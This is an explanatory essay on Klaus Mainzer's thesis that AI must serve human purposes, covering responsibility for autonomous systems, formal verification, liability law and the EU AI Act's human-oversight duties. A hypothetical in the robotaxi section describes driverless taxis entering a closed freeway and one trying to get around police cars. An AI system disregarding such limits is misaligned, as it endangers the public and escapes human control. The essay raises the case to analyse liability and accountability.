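# Klaus Mainzer on ethics, responsibility and human-centered design of AI

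## What does Mainzer mean by AI as a service to people?

Klaus Mainzer (born 1947) is a German philosopher of science who has written about computers and artificial intelligence (AI) for more than thirty years. He holds that AI has to prove itself as a service to people, that engineers should build human aims and values into it during development, and that humans must take responsibility for what it does. His German phrase is *KI als Dienstleistung*. A *Dienstleistung* is work done for purposes that somebody else has set, such as the work of a nurse or a bus driver. The phrase does not refer to the business of renting out AI over the internet.

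Mainzer studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Münster and took his doctorate in 1973 with a thesis on mathematical constructivism, the school that accepts a mathematical object only when someone can construct it. He was a professor at Konstanz from 1981 to 1988 and at Augsburg from 1988 to 2008, where he founded an institute for interdisciplinary computer science. He then held a chair of philosophy at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) until 2016, and founded the Munich Center for Technology in Society there in 2012. He directed the center until 2014 according to the author's note in his *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), or until 2016 according to Alma Mater Europaea's honorary degree brochure, *Klaus Mainzer Doctoris Honoris Causa* (2024). The European Academy of Sciences and Arts, a learned society in Salzburg, elected him president in November 2020 and has since elected him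 to a second term, according to TUM. He was still president in late November 2025, when he gave the keynote at the conference described in Alma Mater Europaea's *The human spirit must prevail over technology* (2025).

### The thesis, link by link

In Mainzer's thesis, people set the purposes of AI, and technology design (*Technikgestaltung*), the deliberate shaping of a technology by human aims and values during its development, builds those purposes in. People can then trust the system because of the way its makers designed it. The purposes have to meet the standard of human dignity and personal autonomy, meaning a person's capacity and right to decide for themselves, as the basic rights in democratic constitutions protect them. Mainzer (2025), in *Grenzen der KI*, states most of this in two sentences of his abstract, but only implies through the word "service" that people set the purposes.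 Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, makes that point explicit. Grunwald (2024), in *Technikgestaltung*, argues that engineers usually develop technology towards ends that people have set, so the task with AI is to shape it as a service to such ends, for example in health care, transport or factory production. His chapter directly precedes Mainzer's epilogue in the *Philosophisches Handbuch Künstliche Intelligenz* by Mainzer, Centrone and colleagues.

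Alma Mater Europaea summarizes Mainzer's demand as attention to social, ecological, ethical and legal matters "from the outset" of an innovation. One of his lecture slides on cars helps explain why the timing matters. The designer starts with the functions the driver needs, arranged so that the driver can understand them, and then breaks those functions down into components that exchange messages. The software for the components comes next, and the sensors, circuits and control units come last. A purpose included at the first step shapes every later layer, instead of having to fit around decisions already made.

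People's trust in a system depends less on its design than it may seem. In the 2025 chapter, Mainzer observes that chatbots can spread dangerous disinformation because they are so widely accepted on social media. People evidently trust systems that nobody designed to deserve it. Mainzer's argument therefore depends on design making systems worthy of trust, rather than on it making people trust them. To make systems more trustworthy, he wants developers to combine machine learning with programs that check proofs and with models of cause and effect, since today's large neural networks remain black boxes even to their engineers.

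Nearly every product is a service to somebody, so Mainzer's thesis would be trivial without the standard of dignity and personal autonomy. Software that profiles citizens to predict crimes, for example, serves the police. A writer in the German monthly Blätter worries that the new technology may help one part of humanity to control the other. "Service to people" therefore has to mean more than service to the customer. The German Basic Law opens with the sentence that human dignity is inviolable, and German courts have long taken this to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. A profiling system can violate this principle even if it does everything its buyer asked for.

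Autonomy and dignity can also conflict. An old man who refuses a fall sensor in his bedroom is exercising his autonomy, but if he falls and lies on the floor until morning, few would call that dignified. Mainzer names both values in his abstract without ranking them, so a designer who accepts his standard still has to decide such cases.

### How the idea developed

Mainzer's wording changed over roughly a decade. The earliest form appears in *Zukunft des Verhältnisses Mensch und Autonome Maschine*, a set of undated Munich lecture slides that cite a 2013 book. The slides cover autonomous systems (machines that carry out tasks without step-by-step human instruction), from robots to whole infrastructures such as power grids and airports. They use "services to people" in the plural, as a plain description of what computers linked to sensors and motors make possible at work, in the home, in the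 care of the old and sick, in traffic and in aviation. Mainzer also warns that trading algorithms can set off financial crises in which no human takes part any longer, and that profiling citizens runs up against what he calls clear ethical and legal limits. The slides do not yet connect these warnings with the word "service", though he may have done so in the talk.

By 2019 the description of AI as a service had become a test that AI might fail. The second German edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("When do machines take over?") ends with two chapters on topics that the publisher presents as new, one on the safety of AI and a thirteen-page one on AI and responsibility. The publisher's summary describes the book as a plea for technology design and includes the sentence "AI must prove itself as a service in society," which also appears in the English edition,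 Mainzer (2019), *Artificial intelligence*. The German verb for "prove itself" is *sich bewähren*, which people use of an employee on probation or a tool in hard use. The summary also includes the question of how people are to secure their individual liberties in a world of AI, which anticipates the constitutional standard. From 2018 to 2019, Mainzer was also spokesman for a position paper on responsibility at acatech, the German academy of engineering.

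The 2025 chapter states the standard explicitly at the end of a mostly mathematical argument. Mainzer starts with what digital computers can and cannot compute in principle. He then discusses AI that follows logical rules and AI that learns statistical patterns from data, which he thinks lacks causal understanding, and calls for a hybrid AI that would join digital, analogue and quantum computing. The purpose of all this is service to people. Mainzer and Kahle's book *Limits of AI* (2024) has a similar balance. Its subtitle lists theoretical, practical and ethical limits, but its five chapters cover the concept of AI, its practical, theoretical and conceptual limits, and the prospects for hybrid AI. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts describes the book as a case for explainable and reliable AI. Mainzer seems to expect logicians and engineers to do much of the work that other writers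 on AI ethics assign to committees and codes of conduct.

### Humanism against transhumanism

Mainzer ends the Munich slides with a choice between transhumanism and humanism. He presents transhumanism as the hope for a "singularity", a leap in quasi-evolutionary development through which technology would overcome the human being as a biological species. Humanism uses technical and social innovation to improve people's living conditions. Supporters of both want progress and may want the same device. An artificial limb that lets an amputee walk is clearly humanist, but the same limb would be transhumanist if it were meant as a first step out of the human body.

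Grunwald (2018) writes that the more ambitious transhumanists envision storing brain contents on a hard disk, repairing the body from inside with tiny robots, living for 250 years, and merging humanity into one "super-brain". He then asks whether they see the end of humanism as a redemption, where the philosopher Hans Jonas would have seen a catastrophe.

Mainzer's side is clear from the thesis, since a service needs someone to serve. If the technology replaces people, nobody is left to set its purposes. But he is closer to the transhumanists than the closing slide suggests. Faszination Forschung (2009), the Munich university's research magazine, captioned his photograph with his remark that we are now continuing evolution by means of technology. The slides also place technology within evolution. They compare about 10 billion bits of information in human genes with about 100 trillion in the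 brain, then add the libraries, databases and robots whose total capacity has long exceeded that of any single brain. Mainzer accepts much of the transhumanists' account of acceleration but rejects their conclusion. He therefore cannot defend humanism by appealing to the direction of evolution. He needs a moral reason, and the one he gives is human dignity.

According to Alma Mater Europaea, Mainzer raised this concern again at the November 2025 conference, where he said the biggest worry about AI today is that it "encroaches on our human identity".

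### What design cannot guarantee

Grunwald shares the aim of AI as a service but is much more doubtful about how far design can secure it. In the abstract of his chapter, he draws three cautions from the history of technology: designers always work under constraints, their success depends on many conditions outside their control, and even when they succeed, their work can have unintended effects.

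The last caution is the most fundamental because it concerns machines that work. In an abstract for a lecture on Jonas in *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, Grunwald recalls that Jonas saw the greatest ethical problem of technical progress in technology that functions. Jonas was thinking of the environment, but Grunwald applies the idea to slow changes in democracy, social cohesion, the labour market and people's picture of themselves, which are hard to measure and which the public notices late. For example, the makers of a navigation app could prove that it always gives every driver the fastest route, and thousands of drivers would still end up on a residential street that was quiet before. Proving that a system has a stated property protects against malfunction, but not against choosing the wrong property or against the effects of a million people using the system at once.

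According to Grunwald, AI makes the difficulty worse because it is harder to predict whether complex systems that organise themselves and learn will reach the ends people set and avoid side effects. An engineer chooses the properties of a bridge, but for a learning system the engineer chooses data and a training procedure, and much of the behaviour results from the training. If the system keeps learning after delivery, earlier tests no longer describe it accurately. Grunwald adds that these features make it at least conceivable that digital technology will run its own course, up to a singularity. Blätter recounts that the German Ethics Council, in its 2023 opinion on humans and machines, had raised the related question of whether technology design and technical progress really follow purposes that people set.

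Mainzer made his name with the theory of complex systems, so he is well placed to understand this point. In his acceptance speech for the honorary degree, which Alma Mater Europaea printed, he explained that in dense traffic the smallest disturbance can cause a sudden jam. He said that nobody can predict single events in such systems, but that the theory can provide early warning. He also denied that political upheavals follow fixed laws like natural events, because people take part in them and can influence them. So he agrees with Grunwald that the future is open and that surprises are normal. But formal proof, the remedy he recommends for learning systems, deals with a different kind of failure.

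Grunwald turns to two methods to deal with the unintended effects. Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's possible consequences, before and during its introduction, usually to advise parliaments and the public. In value sensitive design, the development team finds out whom a product will affect, including people who never use it, asks what those people care about, and turns the answers into technical requirements.

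Suppose a nursing home wants an AI system that detects falls. The assessors would ask what happens if every home buys one, including whether operators will cut the night shift and whether insurers will demand the recordings. The designers would talk to residents, relatives and nurses, learn that residents hate the idea of a camera in the bedroom, and choose a sensor that registers only outlines, with a switch the resident controls. Together, the two methods settle whose purposes count and who checks the results, which Mainzer's formula leaves open. Some uncertainty remains with both methods, because the assessors have to guess how operators and insurers will behave, and both groups have to reassess the detector if it keeps learning.

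### Gabriel's rival picture

Mainzer and Grunwald disagree about means. Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn, disputes the idea that AI merely carries out human purposes. In an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz* in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Gabriel (2026) argues that we can and should develop AI systems that improve us morally. Lüber's (2026) portrait of him, *Does the world even exist?*, gives his slogan as an "ethics with AI" instead of an "ethics of AI".

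Gabriel's argument starts from language. People use words above all to express what they feel, often without noticing how much they reveal, so anyone who types questions into a chatbot also reveals their inner life, and the model finds the patterns in it. For Gabriel, ethics begins when people learn to put their feelings into words and to judge which impulses to follow and which to restrain. A machine that recognizes those feelings well could help with that. Gabriel even claims that today's models know us better than all psychotherapists, pastors and social scientists put together. He cites no study for this comparison, though much of his argument depends on it.

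Mainzer describes ChatGPT as a stochastic machine that recombines patterns. He thinks its success shows how much of journalism and cultural life is recombination too. Mainzer and Markus Gabriel both draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Mainzer for the idea of language games that follow rules and Gabriel for the idea that language expresses a form of life. If Mainzer is right about ChatGPT, people who ask it for moral guidance get back a recombination of what others have already said. Gabriel could answer that the recombination is good enough to be worth consulting, and he does compare AI to a mirror that reflects how we are and how we could be. He grants that the mirror is "still suboptimal" in an interview quoted in Perlentaucher's *Markus Gabriel* (2026).

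The harder disagreement is over who sets the purposes. In Mainzer's chain, people set them and the machine receives them, whereas Gabriel's machine influences people and therefore the purposes they will go on to set. That need not violate personal autonomy. A good teacher also changes what pupils want, and someone may freely decide to become less quick-tempered and look for help. Gabriel's moral adviser could count as a service in Mainzer's sense if users chose it for themselves, knew whose values it carried and could stop using it when they liked. The last condition may be hard to meet because, by Gabriel's own account, chatbots follow each answer with another offer so that users do not turn away.

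## Who answers when an autonomous system causes harm?

Mainzer wants humans to take responsibility for what AI does, and after an accident somebody has to work out which humans. He thinks today's learning systems stand in the way. In a talk to a Franco-German medical forum in May 2019, which Rust and Mainzer (2020) printed in *Die Zukunft der Medizin*, he asks who is responsible when self-driving cars crash. He replies that researchers must do their homework on the foundations of machine learning before anyone discusses ethics and law. The argument behind that reply has four steps:

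1. Nobody can settle who is responsible for a harm, in law or in ethics, without telling causes from effects.
2. A large neural network has so many parameters that nobody can pick out the local causes of what it does.
3. Statistical learning finds correlations in data, and correlations do not explain causes.
4. Statistical learning is therefore not enough for safety-critical systems, such as those in cars or medicine.

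The claim about parameters comes from the way neural networks work. Each artificial neuron multiplies the signals it receives by numerical weights, adds them up, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Mainzer's example is Google Brain, with a million neurons and a billion connections, which is small compared with current models. He says statistical physics can describe how such a network tends to behave as a whole, but not what happened inside it in a particular case. An investigator could print out every weight and still not know why the car drove on. Interpretability researchers can now identify some of the internal patterns behind an output, but they cannot fully explain a single decision in a large model.

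Mainzer conflates ignorance about the patient's body with ignorance about the network. In his medical example, a substance correlates with shrinking tumours, but that does not guarantee a lasting drug. Developing one requires knowing how tumours grow and what the substance does in the cell. A hospital might understand the drug perfectly and still not know why its software recommended it to one patient and not to the next. Conversely, a reader can inspect every entry in a table of ten numbers, but the table may still contain only correlations.

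### Learning causes

Mainzer recommends causal learning to address ignorance about the body. In the 2025 chapter, he distinguishes it from causal reasoning, which starts from a model of causes and effects to work out what an intervention would do. Causal learning infers the model from observations, measurements and interventions, with the help of assumptions about the laws of the field.

Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a substance have smaller tumours. The substance may work, or doctors may have given it mostly to younger patients, who would have done better anyway. If nobody noted the patients' ages, we can't tell from the records which explanation is right, even with a million more of the same kind. If a coin toss decides who gets the substance and the difference disappears, the substance was not the cause. Mainzer calls statistical learning without causal knowledge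 of the field "blind", however much data and computing power it has. He traces the dispute over causal knowledge to the eighteenth century, when David Hume held that people merely associate lightning with thunder out of habit, and Immanuel Kant answered that reason can propose causal laws for experiments to test.

Rust and Mainzer expect that much more research will be needed before software can find a causal model in biochemical data by itself and use it to justify a diagnosis. Even a perfect causal model of the tumour would not explain what happens inside the network, and for that Mainzer turns to proof.

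### Testing and proof

Mainzer often begins with disasters. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. The Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996, and the Boeing 737 Max was in the news when he spoke. He complains that many software users rely on spot tests to save time and money, when ideally a program would be as certain as a mathematical proof.

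Testing shows how a system behaves only in the cases tested. If engineers try 1,000 randomly chosen situations and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A fleet of cars that makes a million such decisions a day might then get 3,000 wrong. Formal verification instead proves that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

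A toy example, which is an illustration and not Mainzer's, shows the difference. A car has two sensors that report how strongly they detect an obstacle, as numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂. When something is in the way, both numbers lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A network with a single hidden neuron computes

*h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

*y* = 2*h* − 0.2

and the car brakes if *y* is greater than 0. A tester might try 0.5 and 0.5, get *y* = 0.8, and see the car brake. But infinitely many pairs remain. The proof covers all of them at once. The sum of the inputs lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so *h* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and *y* lies between 0.4 and 1.2. Since *y* is always above 0, the car always brakes.

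The proof doesn't establish that the sensors work properly. If mud covers one of them and it reads 0.1 while the other reads 0.4, then *h* is 0, *y* is −0.2, and the car drives into the obstacle. The proof is still correct, because the input lay outside the range it covers. The proof also doesn't establish that the rule is right. A plastic bag blowing across the motorway may produce the same readings as a child, and if the car brakes hard for every bag, a lorry will eventually hit it from behind.

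Two of the disasters Mainzer discusses appear to involve flawed specifications. The Ariane 5 reused software from its predecessor, and its faster flight produced a number too large for the space the programmers had reserved. The 737 Max's software relied on a single faulty sensor and pushed the nose down, much as its designers had specified. Neither system contained a neural network, and proving that the software met its specification would have helped only if somebody had written a better specification.

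Larger networks are also harder to verify. The arithmetic in the toy example is easy because the hidden neuron is always active. If a neuron's activity depends on the input, the verifier may have to treat the active and inactive cases separately, and fifty such neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. Verification programs avoid most of these by calculating with rougher bounds, but they may then fail to prove a property that is true.

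In his 2019 slides *From Proof Theory to Proof Assistants*, Mainzer argues that neural networks can in principle be formally verified. He works with Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. He reasons that Coq could verify digital neural networks because they are equivalent to certain automata, which Coq can handle. His example is a switch that sends data from four inputs to four outputs. The proof shows that each of the switch's three modules behaves correctly, and then that the whole switch does. This works because engineers gave each module its own job. Training does not divide a neural network as neatly, so verifying one in practice may be much harder.

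Mainzer sketches a way around the problem for self-driving cars. A recorder logs how the car behaves, causal learning turns the log into a model of that behaviour, and a proof assistant checks whether the model logically implies the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, translated into formal language. The scheme is attractive because nobody has to read the weights, but the proof covers only the model. Because the model comes from a finite log, the car may still do something in fog that it never did while the recorder was running. Testing has the same weakness, which the proof was meant to avoid. The Convention is also hard to translate, since it requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, and somebody has to decide how many metres that is on a wet road.

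### Chatbots that prove theorems

Mainzer argues for proof assistants and is critical of chatbots. In the 2025 chapter, he writes that ChatGPT cannot do even the simplest mathematics. He says it might reproduce the definition of a prime number from its training texts but could not decide whether a given number is prime. In his view, it lacks logical and causal thinking, and it produces computer programs by guessing how to recombine stored fragments rather than by writing them.

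Advances in AI have made these claims outdated. Language models now write working programs and find mathematical proofs that pass a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks the logic of every step. They are not retrieving stored text when they do this.

The argument about responsibility does not depend on the claim about mathematics. It depends on whether people can trace what a system did, and that can be as hard with a very capable system as with a poor one. If anything, people hand more decisions to a system that reasons well. The warning about correlations also still partly holds. A model that can prove theorems may design a better drug trial than a doctor would, but it cannot get an answer from hospital records that do not contain it.

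The proofs even support Mainzer's proposal to combine machine learning with proof assistants. According to lecture slides from the Europa-Universität Flensburg (2026), older theorem provers searched systematically through trees of possible derivations, which grew too fast and yielded no "big ideas". In the newer systems, a language model "plays" against a proof assistant. The model proposes ideas, and the proof assistant, which serves as the standard of truth, rejects the bad ones.

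Lean verifies only the model's output. Once the proof passes, it doesn't matter why the model produced a particular lemma or how many bad ones it tried first. Verifying the model itself would mean proving something about everything it might produce. A correct proof in topology gives no assurance about the same model's advice on chemotherapy.

Checking a system's outputs is much easier than verifying its inner workings, and for some machines it may be enough. A small, verified program could overrule any command from a car's neural network that would bring the car too close to the vehicle ahead, even if the network remained a black box. This only works where there is time to catch a bad output and someone can define precisely what counts as one. A minimum following distance can be given as a number, but nobody has a formula for identifying bad advice to a frightened patient.

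### When every program works

Finance has a gap that neither kind of verification closes. Mainzer worries about trading algorithms that detect market changes faster than people do, and he fears crises that people can no longer control.

Suppose ten funds each run a program that sells a stock when its price has dropped by two per cent. If one fund sells for an ordinary reason, the price can drop enough to trigger a second program, whose sale lowers the price further, until all ten have sold within seconds. Every program did what its owner wanted, and a proof assistant could have confirmed it. An investigator could reconstruct the whole chain from the trading records, but it would still not be obvious who should answer for the harm. Mainzer's first step makes finding causes a condition of settling responsibility, but finding them is not sufficient. Somebody must also have had a duty to look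 after the system as a whole, as a stock exchange does when it halts trading after a sharp fall.

Mainzer acknowledges part of this difficulty. He notes that the many components of infrastructures such as airports are often only partly formalised and share no common semantics, so nobody can check whether the whole system is consistent. This makes proof hardest to obtain in the settings where he expects autonomous systems to matter most.

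### Blame and compensation

Responsibility can mean moral blame or liability, the legal duty to compensate. Moral blame requires a person who could have known better and acted otherwise, but liability often does not. Under the German Road Traffic Act, for example, the keeper of a car generally has to pay when its operation injures somebody, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A court needs to establish that the car caused the injury, but it does not need to know what happened inside the car's computer.

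So Mainzer's first step is too strong as a statement about law. It fits blame better, but even there the relevant causes are seldom inside the network. We blame a drunk driver without tracing his neurons. Similarly, if a manager sent the cars out in snow after testing them only in sunshine, the relevant cause is that decision, and there are probably emails about it.

Mainzer asks who is responsible for accidents with autonomous vehicles, both in the talk that Rust and Mainzer printed and in the slides on proof assistants, but he does not say who should be liable or discuss legal personhood for machines. The publisher's summary of his 2019 book mentions neither liability nor personhood. His demand that humans take responsibility does not imply that he would reject legal personhood for machines, because a limited company is a legal person and its directors can still be to blame.

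A European Parliament resolution of February 2017 started from what lawyers and philosophers call the responsibility gap. *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes this as the case where nobody can clarify which of the researchers, designers, programmers, trainers or operators made the mistake. The Parliament proposed that the Commission study, as one long-term option, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that compensate for the damage they cause. It also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options.

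Philosophers object that a machine cannot be responsible. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2022), in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*, reject the idea of an electronic person because responsibility presupposes reason, freedom and autonomy, which AI lacks. Ammon, Dössel and colleagues (2021), in *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI*, similarly report that a working group of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy reached a dead end in its early debates about whether AI itself could be responsible, and found it more useful to establish who does what in development and use. Loriga (2026), in *The ethics of regulation*, places responsibility with planners, developers, implementers and everyone else with an interest in the system, at least until a singularity arrives. That list is so long that it reopens the responsibility gap, since a victim cannot sue everyone with an interest in the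 system.

These are strong objections to holding machines morally responsible, but the Parliament was mainly concerned with compensation, and companies can owe money under the law even though they have no conscience. The legal objections are therefore more relevant. A reviewer of Meik Thöne's *Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung* finds two of them compelling. An electronic person without assets could not pay anyone, and makers and users could use it to avoid liability, which the reviewer adds would give them less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would supply the missing assets, but the makers or owners would have to pay the premiums, and making them directly liable would be simpler.

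European law has moved in that direction with the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. Member states must adapt their laws by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The German government presented a bill for a new Product Liability Act in 2025.

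The directive deals with the black box by shifting the burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link, the victim only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A company that sells an opaque network therefore bears part of the burden of explaining it, which may do more for explainable AI than appealing to engineers. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the victims of Mainzer's trading crisis would receive no compensation under it.

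### Robotaxis on the freeway

Suppose several driverless taxis enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tries to get around the police cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, but the state bars the company's cars from its freeways.

In this imagined case, the state holds the company responsible without first settling who inside it is to blame. The state only needs to show that the company's cars went where they should not. Finding the cause matters more for fixing the problem, because a company that does not know why its cars drove into a closure cannot be sure they will stop doing it. Mainzer's demand for causes makes more sense as a requirement for repair than as a condition for holding anyone responsible.

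Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published comparisons in which its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence against any blanket claim that statistical methods cannot be safe enough for traffic. It also supports the point by Ammon and colleagues that not using AI can itself be irresponsible where AI does the job better.

Victims of the remaining crashes cannot learn from an average whether a defect caused their injuries or who owes them compensation. Cars that stray into a closure without hurting anyone would not show up in such figures. Deaths are also harder to compare than injuries. On American roads as a whole, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet has to drive many times that distance before its death rate can be compared reliably.

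## What does Mainzer ask of European and German AI policy?

Mainzer wants policy to act before something goes wrong, not only afterward, as when a court awards damages or a state bars a company's cars from its freeways. In the 2019 talk that Rust and Mainzer printed, he says the challenge is whether and how people can certify AI programs before letting them loose on humanity. He thinks it is not enough to let developers tinker and to assess the consequences at the end, when the harm may already be done. He grants that nobody can plan innovation, but he says policy can set incentives for the results people want. Ethics would then encourage innovation instead of slowing it down.

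Mainzer compares this with the social market economy, the German model in which the state sets a framework and companies compete within it. Suppose a government wants hospital software whose recommendations doctors can check. It could commission one institute to build the software, or it could announce that public hospitals will buy only software that passes a published test and let companies compete to build it. The second option is closer to what Mainzer describes, although he names no particular policy instrument in the talk.

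In a lecture on 8 December 2023, *Potential and Limitation of Current AI*, Mainzer said the European Union's AI rules combined product safety with human rights, and he attributed them to fear of opaque machine learning. The rules were not yet law. The European Parliament's vote in June 2023 had only settled its negotiating position, and negotiators reached a provisional deal with the member states around midnight on the day of the lecture. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

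Fear of opacity explains only part of the law. The AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier systems, and the risk level depends mainly on what people use a system for. A small decision tree trained to select job applicants counts as high-risk even if a clerk can read all of it on one page. The human rights half of Mainzer's description fits this case better, since the danger to applicants is discrimination rather than injury.

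### A contest between social systems

In the publisher's summary of Mainzer's 2019 book, the question about individual liberties follows the claim that AI is a key technology that will decide the global contest between social systems. In the talk, Mainzer names Silicon Valley and China as the competitors. He says a successful business model is ultimately all that matters to Silicon Valley's technology companies, even when they support networks in less developed countries on terms they set themselves. In China he sees a state monopoly whose highest values are collective harmony and state security. He contrasts both with the dignity of the individual, which he calls the supreme axiom of parliamentary democracy.

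His remarks on China suggest that he means more than that the society with the best AI will become the richest and best armed. He connects China's ambition to build the fastest supercomputers with its social credit system, and argues that only such computers make it possible to record data on all citizens and rate them centrally. AI would then make possible a kind of society that was not workable before. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central authority could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, which gave free societies an advantage in efficiency. If AI eroded that advantage, defenders of free societies would have to rely more on moral reasons.

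The social credit system is a poor example, though. China has never given every citizen a single national score. The system consists mostly of blacklists, company records and local trials, and much of it concerns matters such as unpaid court debts, which can be tracked without a supercomputer. Facial recognition and automated censorship are better examples of what AI adds to state control. Mainzer's comparison of American companies with the Chinese state also leaves out the American constitution and courts.

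Talk of a contest can itself endanger liberties. If the survival of free societies is at stake, every safeguard that causes a few months' delay starts to look like a threat to freedom, and a government could use that argument to justify giving developers everyone's medical records. Mainzer answers in the talk that Europeans should shape their own world by their own values while they compete. Giving up the values to win would defeat the purpose. He adds that certified algorithms are not enough and that people's own judgement has to become stronger. He does not say what Europe should do if it keeps its standards and falls behind.

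European law now protects some of the liberties directly. The AI Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and using a personality profile alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act of the European Union* (2024), a briefing from a German network of AI experts, lists this incomplete ban among the law's challenges.

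Mainzer returned to Europe's worldwide competition with the United States and China as coordinator of an expert group at the European Academy of Sciences and Arts. In *Digitalization, AI, and Societal Impact*, Mainzer, Aiello and colleagues (2022) want digitalization to make Europe's economy and society more sustainable. They recommend developing AI to strengthen Europe's position, using it to make health systems more efficient, and taking ecological, legal and ethical standards into account. They also want AI to aim at "service systems for society", a phrase close to Mainzer's own. They ask very little of European governments. Two of the eight recommendations concern the Academy's own research and cooperation between its disciplines, and none mentions the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021.

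The individual sections are unsigned, but one is probably Mainzer's, since its author mentions decades of work on complex systems theory. It proposes that Europe treat technologies like a portfolio of shares, holding conventional, brain-like and quantum computing side by side so that a single failure does not ruin the whole. This helps only if the technologies do not all fail together, so three kinds of computer that depend on the same few foreign suppliers would offer little protection.

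The group also treats "digital sovereignty" and human autonomy as nearly the same thing, and relates them to Immanuel Kant's *Mündigkeit*, the maturity to think for oneself. But the two differ, since a country that owns its chips and data centres can still spy on its citizens, and people can have good legal protection while using American software. A passage on cultural heritage, whose subject suggests a different author, defends free expression but then proposes that AI and ethics "apply wise power to harmonically marginalize such noisy factors", apparently meaning divisive narratives, deception and hate. This is uncomfortably close to the collective harmony that Mainzer contrasts with Europe.

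### From a principle to a certificate

Mainzer also took part in German policy directly. On 1 August 2019, the standards institute DIN, the economics ministry and others founded a steering group for Germany's standardization roadmap on AI. DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019) lists Mainzer among the group's 18 members, and the slides of DIN's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) still list him. Some 300 experts worked on the roadmap, so its proposals cannot simply be attributed to him.

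A standard is a published technical document that companies usually follow voluntarily. DIN expects AI standards to increase confidence, help small companies reach the world market, and support compliance with European values. Supporting compliance with values is the hardest of these, because someone has to turn the values into requirements that an examiner can check.

Human oversight, for example, belongs to the first of seven requirements in the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. As a principle, it means little more than that people should stay in control. The AI Act makes it a legal duty for high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. With software that ranks job applicants, a clerk must be able to notice and correct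 a bad ranking, but an examiner can check this only once somebody has devised a test.

A standard could supply such a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it requires the maker to hide 20 wrongly rejected applicants among 200 files, and that the clerks pass if they find at least 18. An examiner could repeat the trial, confirm that the program keeps the clerk's decision instead of its own, and issue a certificate. But if the clerks find exactly 18, or 90 per cent, the sample is so small that their true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. Clerks who know they are in a trial will also read more carefully than they would when they are tired and have 300 applications waiting.

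Mainzer uses the word "certified" more narrowly. In the talk, he calls a program correct or certified if someone can verify, ideally with a proof assistant, that it follows a given specification. Such a proof could show that the clerk's override always takes precedence over the program's ranking, but not that the clerk will notice the mistake. The 2021 test catalogue from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, which also had a member in the steering group, is broader. "Autonomy and control" is one of six areas in which developers analyse the risks, set criteria, document their measures and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2020, the Plattform Lernende Systeme had argued that the need for certification should depend on how much harm a system could do where people use it.

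CAIML's *The European Union's AI Regulation*, a set of slides from TU Wien, outlines the steps from EU law to technical standard. The EU passes a law, European standards bodies work out the technical details, and the Official Journal publishes a reference to the finished standard. Authorities then assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission requested a standard on human oversight in 2023, but Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow progress on key standards.

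Even with a standard in place, the AI Act does not require an outside body to examine the ranking software. The maker assesses its own system, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark. Outside bodies mainly examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already require outside examination, such as many medical devices. Mainzer's demand to certify AI before release goes well beyond this if it means that someone other than the maker has to check the system.

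Who writes the test also matters. Half the members of the German steering group came from companies or business associations, and none came from a trade union or a consumer or patient organisation. DIN invited civil society to join the wider work, but an applicant rejected by ranking software cannot send an engineer to meetings for two years, as the software's maker can.

The German Ethics Council starts with how AI affects people's lives. When Buyx (2023), then its chair, presented the opinion *Mensch und Maschine* on 20 March 2023, she mentioned uses from diagnosing cancer to practising English vocabulary. The council judges AI mainly by whether it expands or diminishes people's ability to direct their own lives. A doctor who lets software read every scan may gradually lose the skill to catch its errors, even if the software has passed every technical test. Mainzer's call for stronger human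 judgement fits this concern, but he says much more about how to verify the program than about how to keep the doctor in practice.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The duty of human oversight does not yet apply because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reports, six days before many of those duties would have started to apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, the law applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The table combines the two earlier stages with the new dates, which come from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS and from the law firm VdA.

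| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including social scoring |
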